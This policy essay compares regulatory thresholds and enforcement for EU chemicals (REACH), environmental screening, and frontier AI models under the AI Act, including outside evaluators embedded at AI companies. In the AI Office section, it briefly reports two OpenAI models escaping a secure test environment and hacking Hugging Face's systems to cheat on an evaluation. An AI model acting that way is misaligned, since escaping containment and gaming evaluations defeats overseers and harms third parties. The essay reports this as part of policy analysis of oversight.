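ECHA can't fine anyone. If a company misses the deadline for supplying data, ECHA refers the case to the authorities in the company's country, who decide on penalties. In one recent year, ECHA finished following up its decisions on 241 substances. About 70% of companies had supplied the data, and ECHA referred the other 30% for national enforcement, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Annual Evaluation Report*.

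The process can be very slow. In BASF's dispute over 1,6-dichlorohexane, about 11 years passed between the registration and the appeal decision. A firm can normally keep selling throughout, because its registration number stays valid. REACH's principle is "no data, no market", but in practice the law is much more reliable at keeping out firms that submit nothing than firms that submit poor data.

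There is a case for leaving the substance on the market. Many failures concern one study out of dozens, and banning a solvent over a flawed algae test would mostly hurt customers who had nothing to do with the failure. The case is much weaker when a firm has no acceptable reproduction study for a substance people handle at home.

The trouble is that a firm may gain from leaving out a test. Suppose the test costs *C*, ECHA checks a share *q* of dossiers and always notices the gap, and a firm that ECHA catches must pay for the test and a fine *F*. Leaving out the test then costs *q* × (*C* + *F*) on average, so the firm does better to run it only if:

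*F* > *C* × (1 − *q*) / *q*

The important tests that ECHA demanded up to 2016 cost €105,000 on average. To deter a firm from skipping one, the fine would have to exceed about €2 million if ECHA checks 5% of dossiers, or €420,000 if it checks 20%. With no fine, the firm loses nothing by skipping the test even if ECHA checks every dossier, because at worst it pays for the test later. More checks find more gaps, but they deter firms much better if national authorities also impose penalties.

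### Honest disputes and deliberate delay

Industry groups dispute that every failed check means a firm has knowingly broken the rules. VCI (2015), the German chemical industry's association, published a detailed response to the first German study. The industry generally argues that guidance has changed since firms submitted their dossiers, and that some failures are disagreements over method, especially over whether data on a similar substance are good enough.

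This must be true of some cases. The EU changed its standard reproduction study in 2015, five years after the first deadline, and the member states had argued for years over which version to require. The agencies' large "complex" category also shows that trained staff often couldn't quickly tell whether a dossier complied. But the argument doesn't excuse a firm that fails to update its dossier once the new guidance is published, and it can't explain a dossier with neither a study nor a proper reason for omitting it.

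ChemSec, a Swedish organisation that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, thinks that some firms delay on purpose. Its satirical guide advises a dishonest company on how to do this. In the guide, the company describes its substance too vaguely for officials to identify, and registers through a shell company with only a mailbox, in a country that rarely enforces the law. When ECHA finally asks for data, the company promises to send them later, insists on the slowest available test, asks for an extension and appeals. If all that fails, it withdraws the registration and starts again with a similar substance under a new name.

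ChemSec says that firms have used all of these methods, but it names no companies and gives no count. An honest firm might also take most of these steps. By ChemSec's figure, almost 40% of registering companies are "only representatives" acting for a manufacturer, and many of them must be genuine. An official who sees an appeal or a request for more time can't easily tell whether the firm that sent it is honest.

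ChemSec's proposed remedies don't depend on firms' motives, which makes them more useful than its accusations. It wants ECHA to analyse the data before issuing a registration number, and to revoke the number if a firm doesn't supply missing data. Checking all the tens of thousands of registrations in advance would be very expensive. Revoking numbers would cost far less, and it would remove a firm's reason to stall, because the firm couldn't sell without a number.

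### Screening decisions based on the developer's word

A council that decides whether a building project needs an environmental assessment has even less information, because the assessment hasn't been done yet. It normally relies on the developer's description of the site and any measures to limit the damage. When the European Commission proposed changes to the EU directive on these assessments in 2012, it listed the screening procedure and the quality of the assessments among the directive's main weaknesses.

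English courts have heard cases in which councils and ministers accepted a promise in place of evidence. *Gillespie* (2003) concerned housing on a former gasworks in London. The minister decided that the project needed no environmental assessment because a planning condition would require the developer to investigate the contaminated soil and clean it up. The Court of Appeal ruled that the minister couldn't assume the clean-up would work before anybody knew how bad the contamination was.

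In *Champion* (2015), a council in Norfolk had decided that two grain silos and a lorry park did not need an environmental assessment while people were still working out how to keep polluted water out of a protected river nearby. The UK Supreme Court found the decision legally defective but let the permission stand, because the authorities had eventually investigated the risk properly by other means.

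Such cases reach court only if a neighbour or campaign group has the money and patience to sue, so they don't show how often screening goes wrong. The German agencies checked thousands of chemical files against one set of criteria, but nobody seems to have done the same for screening decisions. The Brazilian comparison of quarries and petrol stations tested consistency between agencies, but not whether developers describe their projects accurately, because the researchers filled in the forms themselves.

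The 2014 amendment to the directive addressed part of the problem by requiring competent experts to prepare the full assessment report and the authority to have access to enough expertise to examine it. But the amendment doesn't require such experts to prepare the information a developer submits at the screening stage, and a project that passes the screen never gets a full report.

### The AI Office's powers and staff

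The European Commission's AI Office has stronger powers over AI companies than ECHA has over chemical firms. The AI Office can evaluate models itself and demand documents and access to a model, and the Commission can impose fines without going through national authorities. ECHA judges the studies that firms send in and doesn't run rat studies itself.

The powers took effect in August 2026, just after an incident that showed why they might be needed. Stan reported that two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment in July and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI confirmed the incident. A regulator that only reads reports would depend on the company to notice such an event and describe it fully.

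An official at the AI Office can do a completeness check in an afternoon, confirming that a company's safety report covers all four systemic risks in the Code of Practice. The official needs to run the company's hacking test again, or read thousands of records of the model's behaviour, to judge whether the test was hard enough or whether the model performed as well as it could. The evaluation unit had 36 people for this work in July.

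The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf, which would help those 36 people get more done. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, already gives the AI Office technical assistance.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two leading companies gave outside evaluators much better access in the autumn of 2026, but under voluntary agreements rather than law. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that staff from METR had "employee-like access". Six of them work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions.

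METR's first report from inside the company shows how much those redactions matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

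Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These disclosures help, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check its reasoning.

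OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms vary a lot:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks, for the first report | Six people for four months | Six weeks, from early December |
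| Subject | How much AI speeds up AI research | Whether models work covertly against oversight | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |

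Like METR, both organisations can tell the public if the restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential to the agreement. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like". The ban on results about internal-only models is a serious gap, since a company's most capable model is often one it hasn't released. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will at least read them.

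OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September, and several researchers complained that the company hadn't delivered it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for this work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

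Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also thinks that OpenAI fell short of the pledge, but credits it with choosing credible assessors without being forced to. He is less sure about Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and he compares its role to contract work. METR's first task at OpenAI looks closer to an inspection. METR will search the records of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for bad behaviour that the company's own monitoring may have missed, and it sets its own priorities within that run.

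The German agencies could compare thousands of dossiers because every firm had to supply the same kind of data on the same endpoints. Each AI assessor studies a different question at one company, under terms the company negotiated, so their reports can't yet show whether one developer tests more carefully than another.

### Cases per official

The number of cases per official differs greatly between the regimes. ECHA's 2024 figures imply about 67,000 registrations, and it has roughly 600 employees, who do all of the agency's work, not just compliance checks. The number of AI models is Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026.

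| Regulator | Staff | Cases | Cases per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA endocrine program (2021) | About 4 | 1,315 registered pesticides | About 330 |
| ECHA, whole agency | About 600 | About 67,000 registrations | About 110 |
| AI Office evaluation unit | 36 | 77 models above 10^25 operations | About 2 |

ECHA's figure understates its evaluators' workload because many of the 600 staff do other jobs. The table leaves out councils that screen building projects because there is no reliable count of the officials who do the screening.

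Two models per person is too much work if the assessments are as large as METR's or Apollo's. METR's first report from Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks and covered a single question. If all 36 people in the AI Office's unit worked on nothing else for 44 weeks a year, they could finish about 58 assessments of that size annually. Covering four risks for each of 77 models would take 308 assessments. Apollo's project at OpenAI took roughly 100 person-weeks, and the unit could complete about 15 projects of that size a year.

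The unit won't need a separate in-depth study of every risk in every model. Several models come from the same company and share tests and safeguards, and some are too far behind the frontier to deserve much time. Like ECHA, the unit could read all the reports quickly and then study a few in depth, including some chosen at random so that no company could count on avoiding a closer look.

The Commission may hire outside experts to do more of this work, but the people best qualified to check the leading companies are often already working inside them. METR doesn't take Anthropic's money, but it depends on Anthropic's continued consent for its desks, free use of the models and access to internal data. An expert whom the Commission appoints under the AI Act could instead rely on the Commission's legal power to demand access, and wouldn't lose that access by publishing a finding the company disliked.

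## How thresholds are updated when they go out of date

A threshold that gives a regulator a manageable number of cases one year may give it far too many, or the wrong ones, a few years later. The regulated activity may grow, or scientists may discover a danger after lawmakers have set the threshold. The measured quantity can also stop predicting harm, which happens much faster with training compute than with tonnage.

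A tonne of solvent is as toxic as it was in 2007, when REACH came into force. England's 50-megawatt threshold for solar farms became stricter as panels improved, whereas the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations for AI models has become looser. Developers get more capability from each operation than they did in 2023, so some models that would have been among the best in the world when lawmakers chose the threshold now fall below it.

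### How fast the same compute buys more

Researchers measure this drift by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach a given capability. They usually call it *algorithmic progress*, although better training data may account for most of it. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess was that the compute needed falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At a tenfold rate, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today would take 10^24 in a year and 10^22 in three.

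Other researchers get very different rates. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, averaged four published estimates and got the equivalent of about 2.5-fold a year. The average is fairly low partly because one of the estimates includes only improvements that help equally at every scale. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far.

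| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed in three years for what 10^25 buys today |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2-fold | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 6 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 10^22 |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50-fold | 8 × 10^19 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 5 × 10^19 |

Even the slowest rate in the table would cut the compute needed to an eighth in three years. At the best-guess rate, the model would also need fewer than 10^23 operations, the level at which the European Commission normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose, so the AI Act's rules for such models might not apply to it. EU negotiators settled on the 10^25 threshold in December 2023, so about three years of this progress have already happened.

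The range is wide because few developers publish their compute, and because models soon get nearly full marks on any one benchmark, which makes long comparisons difficult. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked directly for models that matched earlier ones with less compute. According to Epoch AI's summary, its central estimate was again tenfold a year, but individual estimates ran from twofold to 400-fold. A simpler comparison suggests a lower rate, of two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on a test of general knowledge.

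The most extreme figures in the table are doubtful for another reason. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that much of the gain comes from methods that work best in large training runs. At 10^16 operations, a decade of progress might have reduced the compute a developer needs by a factor of only 20, compared with thousands for the largest models. A developer with 8 × 10^19 operations may therefore be unable to use many of the improvements behind the 50-fold estimate. But the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, and the results for large models are extrapolations.

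Some of the measured progress comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Such cases belong in an estimate made for the EU's threshold, because the Commission's counting rules also leave out the large model's training. A scientist studying algorithms might exclude them, because somebody had to train the large model first.

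### The shelved revision of REACH

In October 2020 the European Commission announced that it would revise REACH. Its plans included requiring more safety data for the lowest band, 1–10 tonnes, and registration for some polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics and many paints. REACH exempts polymers from registration at any volume. The original law had already required the Commission to review the lowest band and allowed it to propose registering polymers once it had a practical way to identify the risky ones.

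The Commission held a public consultation in early 2022 (pinfa's *REACH revision abandoned*, 2026), then postponed its proposal to revise REACH several times before drafting one in September 2025. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal body that checks the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the draft on 26 September (National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH*, 2026). In October the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told national ministers that there was no new timetable (Agence Europe's *Member States call on European Commission to review REACH regulation*). On 27 April 2026 she told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not reopen the law.

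The official explanation is that companies needed stability. Council of the EU's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background paper for ministers, describes an industry under pressure from energy prices and foreign competition, and warns that a full revision would bring prolonged uncertainty. Industry groups welcomed the decision and environmental groups opposed it. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026) reports that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 93 meetings between the Commission and industry and 14 with civil society. Industry had better access, but the counts don't show whether the meetings changed the outcome.

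The Commission now plans to change REACH through *comitology*, a procedure in which it works with a committee of national representatives instead of putting a new law through Parliament. It can amend the annexes this way but not the main text. The annexes list the data required for each tonnage band, so the Commission could still demand more data at 1–10 tonnes, as National Law Review points out. It appears unable to require registration of polymers, because their exemption is in the main text. The tonnage thresholds are also in the main text, so the Commission can't use comitology to lower the one-tonne threshold to half a tonne.

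Changes to annexes can still be very important. The EU used secondary legislation to add new hazard classes, including hormone disruption, to its chemical labelling law, and the Council of the EU suggests updating REACH's data requirements to match. Requiring a new test may be a better response than changing a tonnage threshold when scientists have only recently learned to recognise a danger.

The Commission also promised better enforcement. Inspectors in 29 countries had recently carried out 2,603 checks and found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. Lowering the threshold would do little about importers who ignore the current one.

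### Raising the solar threshold

The British government updated its solar threshold much faster, because the planning law lets a minister change it by an order that Parliament approves. In July 2024 the government proposed to raise the threshold from 50 to 150 megawatts. It settled on 100 after consultation, and the change took effect on 31 December 2025, about 17 months after the proposal.

Developers have begun to propose solar farms larger than 50 megawatts, but proposals now seem to bunch just below 100 instead. If panels keep improving, a 100-megawatt farm will need less land each year, and a future minister will face the same problem.

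### When an agency may not change the number

The US Environmental Protection Agency tried to update a threshold without that kind of power. The Clean Air Act's permit thresholds of 100 and 250 tons a year suit pollutants such as sulphur dioxide. Sources emit carbon dioxide in far larger quantities, so even the boiler of a big apartment building can exceed those thresholds.

When the EPA began to regulate greenhouse gases, it concluded that these gases also triggered the permit rules. It estimated that applications for construction permits would rise from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000, and the number of sites needing operating permits from fewer than 15,000 to about 6.1 million. So in 2010 it raised the threshold for greenhouse gases to as much as 100,000 tons.

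The Supreme Court rejected the EPA's replacement thresholds in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014). Congress had written the numbers into the statute, and an agency could not change them just because they produced absurd results. The Court took the absurd results as a sign that the EPA had misread the law, and concluded that greenhouse gases alone should not trigger these permits. But the EPA could still require controls on greenhouse gases at plants that needed a permit anyway for other pollutants. Those plants produced about 83% of the greenhouse gases from factories, power stations and other fixed sources, slightly less than the 86% covered under the EPA's version.

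The American AI laws also set their threshold in statute. If 10^26 operations starts to cover the wrong models, the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois will each have to change it. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but the department cannot make the change itself. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

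### The unused power to change 10^25

Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold, a power that the EPA lacked. The Commission does this by a *delegated act*, which takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for an update.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes updating the threshold as something the Commission "may" do to keep singling out the most advanced models. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads the article as requiring the Commission to update the threshold when necessary. The difference could matter in court. In 2015, in a case brought by Sweden, the EU's General Court ruled against the Commission for failing to adopt a delegated act defining hormone disruptors in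 biocides. But the biocides law had set a deadline, while the AI Act leaves open when an update becomes necessary.

Governments started asking for a change before the duties applied. In January 2025, France wanted the threshold updated by 2 August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July, Germany had joined France in pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported revising the threshold and giving companies a way to rebut the presumption. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, calls for a threshold of 10^26.

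The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter joined these calls in July 2025. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's text, they listed four remedies: a new threshold, a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, criteria based on capability, and enforcement priorities limited to frontier-specific risks. The last resembles the plan for REACH, because it would keep the threshold the same and change what happens to firms above it.

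The Commission was due to brief member states on its plans in September 2025. Bertuzzi reported that in April 2026 it still hadn't committed to an update. No delegated act changing the threshold from 10^25 appears to have been published by early December.

### Raising it, lowering it or following the frontier

One argument for raising the EU's threshold is that the AI Act defines systemic risk by reference to the most advanced models, but the threshold of 10^25 operations now covers less advanced ones too. The safety chapter's drafters expected hundreds of models to exceed it within a few years, and a small office that spreads its time over all of them may miss a serious problem in the most capable one.

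Supporters of a higher threshold can also argue that a model adds little risk if anyone can already download an equally capable one. This argument is good for abilities that society has learned to handle, such as writing convincing spam, but much weaker for help with biological weapons, which doesn't become safer when more models can provide it. Some of the calls for 10^26 also had little to do with risk. France and Germany wanted to reduce the regulatory burden on their own companies, which is a legitimate aim but isn't evidence that those companies' models are harmless.

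If the threshold is meant to catch a fixed level of danger, it should fall as training becomes more efficient. If a model trained with 10^25 operations warranted an evaluation in 2023, so does a model with the same abilities trained with a tenth of the compute. The industry submission itself warns that a compute threshold can overlook large gains made with relatively little compute. This supports adding a measure of capability, which the submission also requests, but not raising the threshold.

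Lowering the threshold alone would work badly, because algorithmic progress describes what the best developers can do with a given amount of compute, and many others do much worse. At 10^22 operations, the Commission would have to sort through hundreds of weak models to find the few capable ones. A checklist for smaller developers would probably work better.

A threshold tied to the frontier would rise automatically as developers trained larger models. It might cover every new model within a factor of ten of the largest so far, the version that Kumar and Manning simulated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. Combining that with Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress, and starting from the largest publicly known run of about 5 × 10^26 operations, gives very different thresholds for different aims:

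| Aim | Threshold today | Threshold in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the number fixed | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Keep covering the same capability | 10^25 | 10^22 |
| Cover models within a factor of ten of the largest | 5 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^27 |

After three years, the threshold that follows the frontier would be about 600,000 times as high as the one that follows capability. Better data on algorithmic progress could narrow that gap, but wouldn't show whether regulators should monitor the leading companies or find every dangerous model.

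### Who should change the number

| Who updates the threshold | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Main text of REACH | No formal proposal after five and a half years |
| Minister, with Parliament's approval | English solar farms | Raised from 50 to 100 MW in about 17 months |
| Agency without the power to do so | US greenhouse gas permits | Struck down in court |
| Agency with the power to do so | EU AI Act | No change by early December 2026 |
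| Formula | US merger reports | Adjusted every year |

A legislature has the strongest claim to decide how much risk the public should accept, but it is usually too slow to update a proxy that may drift tenfold in a year. An agency can move faster if the law clearly allows it. The Commission's inaction shows that legal power to update a threshold isn't enough, because changing the number will upset somebody and officials can always justify leaving it alone by saying that the evidence is still uncertain.

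The United States uses a formula to keep its merger-reporting threshold up to date. Companies must report large mergers to the government before completing them, and Congress set the basic threshold at $50 million in 2000. Since 2005 the Federal Trade Commission has adjusted it each year in line with the size of the economy, and by 2025 it had reached $126.4 million. The formula works because the government publishes reliable figures for the economy and no merging company can influence them much.

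AI has no equivalent figure. Developers often keep the size of their largest runs secret, and a single company could raise a frontier-linked threshold for all its rivals by training one enormous model. The largest model also isn't always the best. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, as a newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains. A formula based on algorithmic progress would be even harder to use, because the published rates differ by a factor of 30.

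A fixed date for review may be more practical than a formula. The drafters of the safety chapter suggested reviewing the Code about every two years, which would give companies time to plan. That is rather slow for the compute threshold, because the compute needed for a given capability would fall between reviews by about sixfold at Tadepalli's rate and a hundredfold at Epoch AI's best guess. With a yearly review, the Commission could announce any change several months ahead, so that companies would know the number before starting a training run. The Commission should also have to publish its reasons when it leaves the threshold unchanged.
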